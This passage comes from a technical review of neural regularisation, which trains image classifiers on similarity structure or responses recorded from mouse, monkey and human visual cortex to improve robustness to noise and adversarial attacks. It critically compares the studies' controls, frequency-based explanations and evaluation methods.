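They tested the idea on MNIST, the only image set for which researchers could then train networks to withstand large perturbations. For each digit, the attack searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used the difference between the two images to build a perturbation within a set limit. At an L-infinity limit of 0.4, which lets each pixel change by up to 40% of its full range, people assigned a label different from the original to 37% of the automatically made images and 88% of those made by hand.

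One of the networks had a proof that, for 87% of test images, no perturbation within 0.4 could change its output. Its labels matched people's on only 60% of the automatically made images and on 12% of the handmade ones, no better than guessing. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the wrong behaviour, since the network still output "3" after the 3 had been changed into a 5. In general, the more robust a network was to ordinary attacks, the more often it made this error. Even networks trained to resist only perturbations below 0.1 made it more often than undefended ones.

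Invariance losses can also teach a network to ignore differences that matter if the views are poorly chosen. Rotating digits by 180 degrees, for example, would teach it to treat a 6 as a 9. The class-wise loss that merged all animals into one cluster erased distinctions that the labels were meant to preserve. Hernández-García and colleagues rotated images by at most 22.5 degrees, which is mild enough to avoid such confusions.

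The trade-off has had little practical effect on photographs so far, because the perturbation budgets usually used for them are too small to change the true label. Tramèr and colleagues expect it to appear on photographs once networks can resist much larger perturbations, and they argue that more varied training data could reduce both kinds of error at once.

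## Training a network to match image similarities measured in mouse visual cortex

Anyone using an invariance loss must choose which images the network should treat as alike. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) based that choice on recordings from mouse V1. They measured how cells there responded to thousands of photographs and calculated how similar the responses were for each pair. They then used a form of neural regularisation, training an image classifier to reproduce those similarities while it learned its ordinary task.

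### From recordings to a table of similarities

Li and colleagues chose mice because genetic tools let researchers record about 8,000 units at once. They used two-photon microscopy, which detects neural activity from fluorescence inside the cells. Each mouse had its head fixed but could run on a treadmill while it viewed photographs from ImageNet for half a second each. The photographs measured 64 by 36 pixels and were greyscale, because mice are not sensitive to the colours that matter to people. In each experiment, the mouse saw 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times.

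The repeated photographs show how reliable each cell is. A reliable cell responds differently to different photographs but similarly each time to the same one. For cell $a$, let $\sigma_a^2$ be the variance of its average response from one photograph to another, and let $\eta_a^2$ be the average variance between repeats of a single photograph. Li and colleagues multiplied the cell's responses by

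$$w_a=\frac{\sigma_a}{\eta_a}$$

A cell with $\sigma_a = 2$ and $\eta_a = 1$ gets a weight of 2, while a cell with $\sigma_a = 1$ and $\eta_a = 2$ gets a weight of 0.5. Erratic cells therefore get low weights, even if they fire strongly.

Write $r_i$ for the list of weighted responses to photograph $i$, and $\bar r$ for the average list over all photographs. The similarity of photographs $i$ and $j$ is

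$$S_{ij}=e_i\cdot e_j,\qquad e_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\|r_i-\bar r\|}$$

The similarity of two photographs is 1 if they move the whole population's response away from its average in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. The table of these values for every pair is the representational similarity of mouse V1. For the 100 repeated photographs, the tables were stable across animals and days, and varied much less from scan to scan than responses to one photograph varied from repeat to repeat.

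The other 5,000 photographs had only one noisy response each. For the repeated photographs, similarities calculated from single presentations correlated at only 0.39 with those calculated from averaged responses. Li and colleagues therefore trained a three-layer convolutional network to predict each cell's response from the photograph, the pupil's position and size, and the animal's running speed. The network always gives the same output for the same input, and it separates the effect of the image from those of eye movement and running. They gave less weight to cells that the network predicted poorly. Similarities calculated from the network's outputs correlated at 0.73 with those from the averaged recordings and spread over a wider range.

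Li and colleagues averaged the modelled similarities over eight scans to get a 5,000 by 5,000 table, which covers about 12.5 million distinct image pairs. The classifier's target therefore comes from an artificial network fitted to the mouse recordings, rather than directly from the recordings.

### Training the classifier

The classifier was a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, and its task was to label greyscale CIFAR-10 images. At each training step it processed a batch of CIFAR-10 images to calculate the classification loss and then a batch of photograph pairs from the mouse experiment to calculate the similarity loss. The total was

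$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\big[\operatorname{arctanh}(S_{ij}^{\text{CNN}})-\operatorname{arctanh}(S_{ij}^{\text{neural}})\big]^2$$

with $\alpha = 20$ in the main experiments. The arctanh function stretches the range from −1 to 1 over the whole number line, so errors near the ends cost more. If the target is 0.4 and the network produces 0, the squared difference is 0.18. If the target is 0.9 and the network produces 0.5, the gap is again 0.4 but the squared difference is 0.85. The loss therefore penalises errors most heavily on pairs that the mouse data mark as very alike or very opposed.

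Li and colleagues had no principled way to decide which layer of a ResNet corresponds to V1, so they let training decide. They calculated the similarity $S_{ij}^{(k)}$ at five evenly spaced layers and combined them as

$$S_{ij}^{\text{CNN}}=\sum_k \gamma_k\,S_{ij}^{(k)},\qquad \gamma_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k\gamma_k=1$$

The weights $\gamma_k$ started equal and changed during training. In nearly every run they concentrated on one layer, most often the fifth and never one beyond the ninth. A single early layer is then matched to the mouse data. Only the classification loss trains the later layers directly, and the mouse data affects them only through the input they receive from earlier layers.

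A network could also learn to predict the recorded responses through an added linear layer, as other researchers later did with monkey data. Li and colleagues considered this a looser constraint, because the linear layer can compensate for many distortions of the network's features. Matching similarities constrains the features themselves, but it roughly doubled the training time, to about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor.

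### Accuracy under noise and attack

The regularised network kept about 50% accuracy at the highest level of Gaussian noise added to the test images, compared with about 20% for the ordinary network. On clean images, the regularised network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one. A larger ResNet showed the same pattern on greyscale CIFAR-100.

Li and colleagues compared this network with three others trained with the same loss but different targets. The first target was the mouse table with its entries shuffled. The second was similarities from an early layer of VGG-19, an ordinary image network whose features at that layer resemble V1. The third was similarities from the raw recordings, without the predictive model. The shuffled and VGG targets both improved accuracy under noise, but less than the modelled mouse similarities did. The raw recordings did not give the same improvement,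 which Li and colleagues attributed to the variability of the responses.

For adversarial attacks, they measured the smallest perturbation that changed the network's label for each of 1,000 test images and reported the median. They used PGD for the L-infinity norm and an attack that follows the decision boundary for the L2 norm, and tuned both attacks separately for each network.

| Target of the similarity loss | Median L-infinity distance | In levels out of 255 | Median L2 distance |
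|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| VGG features | 0.0028 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Modelled mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| None, with adversarial training | 0.029 | 7.4 | |

Training with the mouse data increased the median L-infinity distance by 36%, but the distance remained below one grey level. The standard CIFAR-10 budget is about nine times that distance. Adversarial training gave a distance almost twelve times that of the ordinary network. Li and colleagues noted as an advantage of their loss that, unlike adversarial training, it does not target any particular norm.

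Gradient masking probably does not explain the gain in the L2 norm, because the L2 attack uses the gap between the two highest logits and so avoids the cross-entropy gradients that vanish when a network is overconfident. Li and colleagues gave a further argument in a supplement, where they attacked newer versions of the networks with seven methods. They wrote that attacks limited by the L0 norm, the number of altered pixels, worked equally well on all networks, which would be unlikely if masked gradients protected one of them. But the supplement's text lists gains under the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, while the caption to the results lists L0, L1 and L-infinity. If the caption is correct, the L0 attacks did not work equally well on all networks, and this argument fails.

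Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) found a larger gain in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, which tested a mouse-regularised ResNet-18 with targeted attacks. The average smallest L-infinity perturbation needed to fool the network rose from 1.34/255 for the ordinary network to 3.09/255 for the regularised one. Targeted attacks need larger perturbations, which explains why both figures exceed those of 2019, but not why the ratio between them grew from 1.4 to 2.3. The main text compares the regularised network only with an ordinary one, so it does not show how much of the gain a shuffled table would have produced. The regularised network's distances had a standard deviation of 1.61/255, so a budget of 8/255 is about three standard deviations above the mean, and few images would withstand an attack of that size.

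### How much of the gain a shuffled table gives

A shuffled table contains the same numbers as the real one but assigns them to the wrong pairs, so it has no information about which photographs the mouse brain treats as alike. The share of the L-infinity gain that remains is

$$\frac{0.0030-0.0025}{0.0034-0.0025}=\frac{0.0005}{0.0009}\approx 56\%$$

The same calculation for the L2 norm gives 0.02/0.04, or 50%. The published distances are heavily rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 67% for L-infinity and from 25% to 75% for L2. Roughly half of the adversarial gain therefore comes from having a similarity loss at all. The part that depends on the correct mouse similarities is about 0.0004, or a tenth of a grey level.

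A meaningless table helps, plausibly because a network cannot fit random targets without memorising the pairs. Without memorising them, it does best by giving every pair about the average similarity, which is close to zero because the calculation first subtracts the mean response. The loss would then push the responses to different photographs towards right angles and discourage the network from representing them all along a few shared directions.

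The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted *Learning from brains how to regularize machines* (2019). One peer reviewer praised the shuffled control, and asked what the mouse similarities contained that an ordinary network lacked and why the experiment used an animal with such poor eyesight. Another doubted that the method was practical, given the effort of recording from animals. Li and colleagues agreed that they did not know which aspects of the neural representation made the method work, and called this the most important question.

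### Pixel similarity in place of recordings

In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) proposed a method that doesn't use mouse data. They started by comparing the modelled V1 similarities with a simpler measure. They treated each photograph as a list of pixel values, subtracted the mean, scaled the list to length 1 and took the dot product of the lists for each pair. This pixel similarity correlated at 0.83 with the V1 similarity, so a linear function of one accounts for about 69% of the variance in the other.

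Replacing the mouse similarity table with pixel similarities gave some protection against Gaussian noise and against the Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's predicted labels. Unlike the mouse table, it did not help against fast-gradient-sign perturbations computed on an ordinary network and transferred to the regularised one.

Attias and colleagues then replaced each pixel similarity $p_{ij}$ with a target $T_{ij}$ that can only be 1, −1 or 0:

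$$T_{ij}=\operatorname{sign}(p_{ij})\ \text{ when } |p_{ij}|>Th,\qquad T_{ij}=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

They mostly set the threshold $Th$ to 0.8 and $\alpha$ to 10. In practice the extreme targets are just inside ±1, because arctanh is infinite at ±1. The loss now pulls the network's responses together for pairs of photographs with nearly the same pixel pattern, makes them opposite when one photograph resembles the negative of the other, and pushes them towards right angles for every other pair.

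With this target, the network matched the one trained on modelled mouse data in the tests with Gaussian noise, transferred perturbations and the Boundary Attack. The method also worked with colour images and with photographs from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 in place of the ImageNet ones. Using as few as 100 photographs, which form 4,950 pairs, brought a meaningful gain. The method did better than an ordinary network on the image corruptions of greyscale CIFAR-10-C, but fell short of leading robust models from RobustBench in a comparison on colour images.

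The success of the threshold suggests that the useful difference between the mouse table and the plain pixel table may be contrast, which a simple formula can supply. Attias and colleagues observed that the V1 similarities had a similar overall structure to the pixel similarities but a wider range, and thresholding widens the range as far as possible. Li and colleagues had also found that similarities from their predictive model spread more widely than those from averaged recordings, and thought this made them a better training target. The threshold also sets the target to 0 for every pair that is neither very similar nor nearly opposite, probably the great majority. This is close to what a shuffled table would encourage, except for near-duplicates.

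These tests are much weaker than the ones Li and colleagues ran. Attias and colleagues focused on black-box attacks, which they considered closer to real threats, and did not compare the two targets under PGD. Single-step perturbations transferred from another network are a mild test. The Boundary Attack starts from a large perturbation and gradually shrinks it, but by default they ran it for only 50 steps, so the distances it found may be well above the true minimum. They also accepted settings that reduced clean accuracy by up to a tenth of its original value, so a network with 90% accuracy could fall to 81%.

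Attias and colleagues found that their regulariser did not protect against SimBA, a black-box attack, and that the network trained on mouse data performed about the same. SimBA changes one pixel, or one wave-like pattern across the image, at a time and keeps any change that lowers the network's confidence in the correct class. It does not use gradients, so exposing the weakness does not require a stronger white-box attack. The shared failure also suggests that the two losses change the network in much the same way.

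### Reliance on coarse detail

The proposed explanation for this change is based on spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, and a wave's spatial frequency is the number of its cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, while high frequencies carry edges, fine texture and most pixel-level noise. A network that relies on low frequencies should be hard to fool with fine patterns.

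Pixel similarity favours low frequencies automatically. If $X(u)$ is the strength and position of the wave with frequency $u$ in image $x$, and $N$ is the number of pixels, then

$$x\cdot x'=\frac{1}{N}\sum_u X(u)\,\overline{X'(u)}$$

where the bar marks the complex conjugate. Each wave contributes according to the product of its strengths in the two images. A coarse wave four times as strong as a fine one in both images can therefore contribute sixteen times as much. In natural photographs the coarse waves are much the strongest, so two photographs have a high pixel similarity when their broad layout agrees, almost regardless of fine detail. A network that matches these similarities has to treat such photographs as alike.

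The mouse data have the same bias. In the 2023 study, Li and colleagues found that a few components describe most of the V1 similarity structure and respond to coarse patterns. They also used published measurements showing that mouse V1 cells prefer about 0.04 cycles per degree of visual angle. The photographs in the mouse experiment were about 67.5 degrees high, so the preferred frequency is about 2.7 cycles per image.

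Three kinds of evidence show that the trained network inherited the bias. The first is the frequency content of the smallest perturbations that fool it. Li and colleagues found that the frequency below which half of a perturbation's power lies fell from 0.442 cycles per pixel for the ordinary network to 0.316 for the regularised one, or from about 14 to about 10 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image. Attias and colleagues found a similar shift with their pixel target, using the Boundary Attack with 10,000 steps.

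The second comes from common corruptions. In both studies, regularisation improved accuracy more on high-frequency corruptions, such as Gaussian noise, than on low-frequency ones, such as fog and brightness.

The third is a direct test with hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of a photograph from another class. Li and colleagues varied the cutoff frequency between the two and found the point where the network was equally likely to choose either class. For the ordinary network, this point was 0.528 of the highest frequency that a row of pixels can represent. For the mouse-regularised network it was 0.371, which means that this network needed a smaller range of low frequencies to favour the class of the low-frequency photograph.

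The same pattern appears in networks trained without brain data. Li and colleagues found lower half-power frequencies in seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and two trained to handle corruptions than in ordinary networks. Across the models, the larger the minimum perturbation needed to fool a network, the lower its half-power frequency tended to be. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that robust networks have preferred spatial frequencies closer to those of monkey V1 than non-robust networks do. Robustness training can evidently produce this resemblance to cortex, so the resemblance alone does not show that imitating cortex makes a network robust.

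To test whether low frequencies cause the robustness, Li and colleagues put a fixed blur in front of a ResNet-18 and trained the network from scratch. The blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, using Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. It keeps about 68% of the strength of a wave with three cycles across a CIFAR-10 image, about 6% at eight cycles, and almost nothing at sixteen. An attacker who uses fine patterns therefore has to use much more of the allowed perturbation to have the same effect on the layers behind the blur. The blurred network still classified about 90% of clean images correctly, and Li and colleagues reported that it was about as robust as the other robust networks in their comparison. A second network, which kept only the 512 strongest components of the 3,072-value images, also became more robust.

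Accuracy on corrupted images rose and then fell as the blur increased. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained networks lay close to the blurred networks' curve, which suggests that frequency explains much of how adversarially trained networks behave on corrupted images. The fit was worse on ImageNet.

### Where the frequency explanation weakens

Most of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10, an image set that may be unusually favourable to the method. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affect a network's output. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks these were high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted them lower. For ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet they were low to middle frequencies even before adversarial training. The difference appeared with more than one type of network. Removing 90% of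 the lowest band of frequencies during training reduced accuracy by about 2% for a CIFAR-10 network and about 35% for an ImageNet network. A loss that makes a network rely less on fine detail would thus remove a real weakness on CIFAR-10, but ImageNet networks have less of that weakness.

Maiya and colleagues also object to using blur as evidence. The complementary test would be to remove low frequencies and see whether robustness changes, but low frequencies carry much of the information about the label, so removing them also damages ordinary recognition. The evidence is mixed even for CIFAR-10. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that ordinary networks trained on this dataset are sensitive to both low- and high-frequency perturbations, and that the frequencies of an attack depend on the model as well as the data.

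Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested the explanation by changing the training images instead of blurring the input. They scrambled the positions of the waves outside a chosen spatial-frequency band in 30% or 50% of the images, while keeping the waves' strength. This left recognisable structure only in the chosen band, and the networks came to rely on that band more. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 50 ImageNet classes and attacked them with PGD at budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

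Networks biased towards low frequencies were as robust as the ordinary network or slightly more so. One of the low-frequency bands covered frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image, including the 2.7 cycles that Li and colleagues estimated for mouse V1. A bias towards 28 to 56 cycles per image, the band on which human recognition depends most, reduced robustness. Networks aligned with recordings from human visual cortex had shifted their frequencies much less than the biased networks but gained more robustness. Shao and colleagues concluded that the frequency shift is mostly a by-product of learning brain-like representations, although low frequencies may make a limited contribution to robustness.

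Their result does not fully contradict the blur experiment. One of their conditions used the same 1.5-pixel blur to define its band, but on images 224 pixels wide instead of 32, so it preserved detail about seven times finer relative to the image size. Changing the training images also leaves an attacker free to use high frequencies at test time, whereas a fixed blur weakens them before they reach the network. Shao and colleagues see this filtering as a drawback for research because it also changes the gradients that white-box attacks follow, which makes it hard to tell whether robustness comes from a smoother gradient or a better representation.

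### Whether the benefit is biological

The evidence favours a simple explanation of the mouse experiment, in which the loss makes the network's responses to different photographs less similar, except when the photographs share a coarse layout. Both mouse V1 recordings and thresholded pixels provide suitable targets for this. Equal scores in a few black-box tests do not prove that the two targets have identical effects, and a comparison under PGD or AutoAttack could still reveal an advantage for the recordings. Because the pixel targets cost almost nothing, anyone who prefers the recordings now has to demonstrate that advantage.

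The predictive model adds another uncertainty. Raw recordings did not give the same boost, so the useful target came from a small convolutional network that Li and colleagues had regularised heavily. The network's design may partly explain why it favours coarse, reliable features, if it does. Testing similarities from an untrained copy, or from one fitted to some other smooth signal, would help to separate the network's contribution from the mouse's.

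If coarse detail is the main cause, the gain also has little to do with the human ability that motivated the hypothesis. People recognise objects despite adversarial perturbations while also seeing fine detail, whereas mice have low visual acuity and their V1 favours coarse patterns. Li and colleagues estimated 16.3 cycles per image for monkey V1, using the same calculation that gave 2.7 for the mouse. A network trained on monkey recordings shifted much less towards low frequencies, but fooling it still took larger perturbations than fooling its baseline, so they suspected that monkey V1 also encodes robust features of another kind.

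## Training a network on recordings from monkey and human visual cortex

Several groups have moved from mice to primates and trained networks on recordings from macaque monkeys and humans. These recordings also cover later areas of the ventral stream, including inferior temporal cortex (IT). Only some of these groups tested their networks against adversarial attacks. The others used noise, blur and other common corruptions.

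### Predicting responses and aligning representations

One way to use recordings is to give the network a second task. Researchers attach a readout $W$, a layer of adjustable weights, to one of the network's layers and train it to predict how the recorded neurons responded to each image. If $h(x_i)$ is the list of activations in that layer for image $i$, and $r_i$ is the list of recorded responses, a typical loss is

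$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|W h(x_i)-r_i\big\|_2^2$$

The network and the readout learn together, which is called co-training, and the researchers discard the readout afterwards.

The other way is to align the layer with the recordings by comparing how each of them arranges the same set of images. The mouse similarity loss did this, and so does centred kernel alignment (CKA), which later work used. Put the network's activations in a table $X$ with one row per image and one column per unit, put the neurons' responses in a similar table $Y$, and subtract each column's mean. In its linear form,

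$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value runs from 0 to 1, and training pushes it upwards. It is 1 when the dot products between images follow the same pattern in the network as in the brain.

Li and colleagues object that a linear readout constrains the network less than similarity matching does. Suppose, for example, that a neuron follows an image feature $a$. One of a layer's two units carries $a$ at a hundredth of full strength, and the other carries an unrelated feature $b$ at full strength. A readout with a weight of 100 on the first unit and 0 on the second predicts the neuron perfectly, so the prediction loss is zero. Yet the CKA is only 0.0001, because the similarities between images in this layer depend almost entirely on $b$. If $b$ is a fine texture that an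 attacker can easily alter, the classifier can still rely on it.

The looser constraint, which uses a readout, lets the network keep features that the unrecorded neurons carry. A few hundred recorded neurons are a small sample of a visual area, and a network forced to reproduce their similarities exactly may lose those features.

### Co-training on monkey V1

Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) used the prediction method in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*. They recorded 458 V1 neurons over 32 sessions in two awake macaques that held their gaze on a fixed point. The monkeys saw about 24,000 greyscale ImageNet photographs for 120 milliseconds each, and the researchers counted each neuron's spikes from 40 to 160 milliseconds after a photograph appeared.

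Safarani and colleagues trained a version of VGG-19 to classify greyscale Tiny ImageNet pictures and to predict V1 responses from its fifth convolutional layer, which earlier work had found best for predicting V1. As in the mouse experiment, they first fitted a separate network to the recordings and used its predictions as the target responses. This gave them a noise-free response for each of the 100,000 training pictures, even though the monkeys had seen a different set.

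Rather than fix the balance between the two tasks by hand, they let training set it through two adjustable noise levels, $\sigma_c$ for classification and $\sigma_n$ for neural prediction:

$$L=\frac{1}{\sigma_c^2}L_{\text{CE}}+\frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2}L_{\text{MSE}}+\log\sigma_c+\log\sigma_n$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $L_{\text{MSE}}$ is the mean squared error of the predicted responses. Setting the derivatives with respect to the noise levels to zero gives $\sigma_c^2=2L_{\text{CE}}$ and $\sigma_n^2=L_{\text{MSE}}$. The first two terms then each equal one half, so the objective becomes $\tfrac12\log L_{\text{CE}}+\tfrac12\log L_{\text{MSE}}$ plus a constant. Cutting either loss by 10% therefore lowers the objective by the same amount, whatever units the losses are in.

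They tested the network on 14 common corruptions at five severity levels. For each corruption, they divided the network's accuracy by the ordinary network's accuracy, and they averaged the 14 ratios to get a robustness score.

| Second task | Clean accuracy | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 100% |
| Recorded V1 responses | | 109% |
| Predicted V1 responses | 46.3% | 118% |
| Predicted V1 responses, shuffled | 44.7% | 98% |

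A score of 118% is a modest gain. If the ordinary network classified 20% of the pictures correctly under some corruption, a network with that score would typically classify 23.6% correctly. The gain came from 9 of the 14 corruptions, mostly noise, blur and digital damage such as pixelation. Robustness to weather effects did not improve. Shuffling the responses across images removed the entire benefit, whereas the shuffled mouse table had kept about half of the adversarial gain. Among networks trained with different amounts of neural data, those that predicted V1 better were also more robust, after allowing for clean accuracy.

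Safarani and colleagues also tested whether a prediction task can transfer robustness. They trained a network directly on the corruptions, froze its early layers, and retrained the rest on clean pictures. They then generated V1 predictions from the frozen layers and used them as the second task for a fresh network. The fresh network was never trained on corrupted pictures, but in most cases it was nearly as robust as the first, and its clean accuracy was 49.6%. A linear readout therefore constrains a network enough to transfer robustness when the source has it, despite Li and colleagues' objection. The monkey-trained network's lower clean accuracy probably comes from the V1 targets rather than from having a second task.

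To see what the network had learned, Safarani and colleagues reconstructed noisy pictures from the activity of the co-trained layer. They capped the total contrast so that the reconstructions would favour the features the layer was most sensitive to. Reconstructions from the monkey-trained network had less background noise and stronger object boundaries than those from the ordinary network. Giving the original noisy picture the same frequency content as the reconstruction did not reproduce the effect, so a shift towards coarse detail cannot fully explain it.

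Safarani and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks, so the evidence that training on monkey V1 recordings helps against them still comes from the 2023 study by Li and colleagues.

### Alignment with monkey IT

A loss on the fifth layer does not prevent later layers from amplifying a small change until it alters the classifier's output. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) applied the constraint near the end of the network instead. They recorded from IT in six macaques through implanted electrodes. They then fine-tuned every layer of CORnet-S, a network already trained to classify ImageNet, whose stages correspond to areas of the ventral stream. The training aimed to bring the network's late-stage responses closer to those of IT while preserving its accuracy on object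 recognition. The alignment loss used CKA, which has no fitted readout that could compensate for a mismatch.

They varied the training conditions to produce a set of networks that resembled IT to different degrees. They measured this resemblance on two sets of images with different statistics and on animals whose recordings were not used in training, so a network could not score well by memorising the quirks of one monkey's electrodes. The networks that resembled IT more were also more robust to adversarial attack, and their pattern of errors from image to image was closer to that of people, even though the training used no human data.

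The improvements carried over to images of a different style but not to kinds of object missing from the IT training set. This is a serious limit for a defence, because the monkeys in *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) had seen computer-generated pictures of single objects from only ten categories, whereas ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The failure to transfer also suggests that the alignment probably rearranged how the network represents those particular objects, rather than giving it a general way to ignore small perturbations. Jain and colleagues suggest that uniform pictures like the computer-generated ones evoke more consistent responses in cortex, which may have strengthened the effect for those ten categories.

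The central finding is that resemblance to visual cortex correlates with robustness across networks, but a training condition can raise both without one causing the other. Changing only the brain area that supplies the training targets helps test whether the relationship is causal.

### Guidance from successive human areas

Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran that comparison with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Their data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of high-resolution scans made while people looked at thousands of photographs. For their main results they used 9,841 photographs and one participant, chosen for signal quality. They found a similar pattern in three other participants.

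They compared seven areas: V1, V2, V4 and four later ones, VO, PHC, LO and TO. For each area, they trained a ResNet-18 on 8,859 of the photographs to predict the pattern of activity, then froze this predictor. They trained a second ResNet-18 to classify 50 ImageNet categories and, through a readout on its last layer before the classifier, to reproduce the frozen predictor's output. The loss has the form given above for prediction, with the predictor's output in place of $r_i$. They removed the readout before attacking a network.

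Every guided network was more robust to L-infinity PGD than the unguided one. Guidance from V1 and V2 helped least, and about equally. V4 helped more, LO, VO and PHC helped more than V4, and TO helped most. The order was the same under single-step attacks, DeepFool (an L2 attack) and AutoAttack. It also held when the networks' features were reused to caption photographs. On CIFAR-100, whose images are much smaller, the gains were smaller but the order was the same.

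The AutoAttack result makes gradient masking an unlikely explanation for the order. Perturbations computed on the unguided network and transferred to the others also did less damage to networks guided by later areas. Shao and colleagues also trained ordinary networks with heavier weight decay, a penalty on large weights, until the loss around test images was about as smooth as in the guided networks. The guided networks still resisted transferred perturbations better than these did. They also relied more on an object's shape and less on its texture. The study did not compare the guided networks with adversarially trained ones, so it does not show how close they come to the standard defence.

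Three controls tested whether any extra target would produce the same gain. In two, the V1 or TO predictor received a different photograph from the one given to the classifier. In the third, the target came from a predictor with random, untrained weights. None produced a comparable gain. The untrained predictor is the most informative control because its output still depends on the picture, and similar pictures still give similar outputs. The predictor's design, which may have contributed to the benefit in the mouse experiment, is evidently not enough on its own here.

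In their earlier study, Shao and colleagues reported each network's accuracy under attack as a fraction of its own clean accuracy. This can overstate the robustness of a poor classifier. A network that falls from 80% to 20% scores 0.25, while one that falls from 60% to 18% scores 0.30, although it gets fewer attacked images right. The same adjustment would raise the shuffled control of Safarani and colleagues from 98% of the baseline to about 108%, making a useless treatment look effective. The 2026 study by Shao and colleagues avoids this problem by using what it describes as the area under the curve of plain accuracy across its range of attack budgets. Over five training runs per condition, the later visual areas still gave the larger gains.

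### Why later areas might help more

The obvious explanation for these results, though not the only one, is that the ventral stream builds up robustness step by step and a network inherits as much as its target area has. TO is a motion-sensitive area that researchers seldom study for object recognition, so its first place is surprising if the order reflects progress towards recognising objects. TO also had the cleanest fMRI signal and the most accurate predictor, so Shao and colleagues could not tell whether it gave the best results because of what it represents or because its recordings were better.

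The choice of layer also puts V1 at a disadvantage. Data from all seven areas guided the same late layer, which averages each feature over the whole image and so discards most information about position, on which V1 responses depend heavily. According to Jain and colleagues, Federer and colleagues (2020) found that monkey V1 data helped only when it constrained the early layers, and that applying it later made a network worse than its baseline. A fair comparison would pair each area with the layer that matches it best. Even the gain from human V1 is hard to interpret, because fMRI is too slow to separate V1's first response to an image from feedback from later areas.

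The 2025 revision of Shao and colleagues' paper, titled *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a mechanism for the gains in robustness based on category manifolds. A category manifold is the cloud of responses that all the images of one category produce in a visual area. Along the human ventral stream, these clouds become more compact and easier to separate with a flat boundary. The guided networks inherited both properties, and how strongly they did so predicted their gains in robustness. The researchers then trained networks on the geometry of the clouds alone, without the response to each image, and later visual areas again improved robustness more than earlier ones.

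This fits the way attacks work, because a perturbation has to move the response further to change the label if the images of each category form a tight cluster far from the boundary. It also makes the role of the brain less certain, because a target that specifies only how categories are arranged might instead come from human judgements of which objects are alike, or from the features of a larger network. The random and mismatched targets contain no sensible arrangement of categories, so comparisons with them cannot show whether the arrangement has to come from the brain.

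The 2026 study found that a shift in spatial frequencies contributed little, although the evidence for it had also looked convincing at first. Across the guided and control networks, gains in robustness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with reliance on the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image, and of 0.87 with reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles. But when Shao and colleagues trained networks to favour both bands at once, robustness fell below the baseline, and the networks did not arrange images more like the human brain does. Even a brain-like property that correlates this strongly with robustness may therefore not improve it, which is a reason for caution about the correlation between resemblance to IT and robustness as well.

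### Dependence on data and controls

Jain and colleagues provide the least encouraging comparison of V1 with later areas. They trained CORnet-Z, a small network with one layer per visual area, to classify CIFAR-100 while aligning its layers with macaque recordings. The V1 data covered 166 neurons and 7,250 image–response pairs. The V4 and IT data covered 88 and 168 recording sites, respectively, and 3,200 images. They repeated each condition ten times with matched random seeds and corrected for the number of tests. They measured accuracy on 19 image corruptions but did not test adversarial attacks.

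Their first alignment loss, deep canonical correlation analysis, passes the layer's activations and the neural responses through two small networks and maximises the correlation between the outputs. With this loss, aligning IT alone helped with two corruptions, pixelation and JPEG compression, but aligning V1 alone, V4 alone or all three areas together brought no significant gain on any corruption. Another loss, VICReg, makes the two outputs for the same image similar while keeping the outputs varied across images. Applied to all three areas, it improved accuracy under contrast changes, fog, frost and altered colour saturation. These are mostly not the corruptions on which Safarani and colleagues saw gains.

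The design may explain part of the weakness. The small networks between the layer and the recordings have several layers each and reduce both sides to ten numbers. By Li and colleagues' argument, this constrains the layer even less than a linear readout would, because the added networks can do much of the matching themselves. The classifier was also poor, with a clean accuracy of about 45%.

With deep canonical correlation analysis, shuffling the recordings made accuracy much worse on all 19 corruptions. Comparing only correct and shuffled recordings would therefore have suggested that the neural data helped a great deal, although for most purposes the correct recordings were no better than none. Because a mismatched target can harm a network, an experiment with a shuffled control also needs a baseline trained without recordings. Safarani and colleagues had both, and their shuffled network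 scored about the same as the baseline on corrupted pictures. With a third loss, InfoNCE, which trains the network to pick out the response that belongs to each image, shuffled recordings gave the same results as correct ones.

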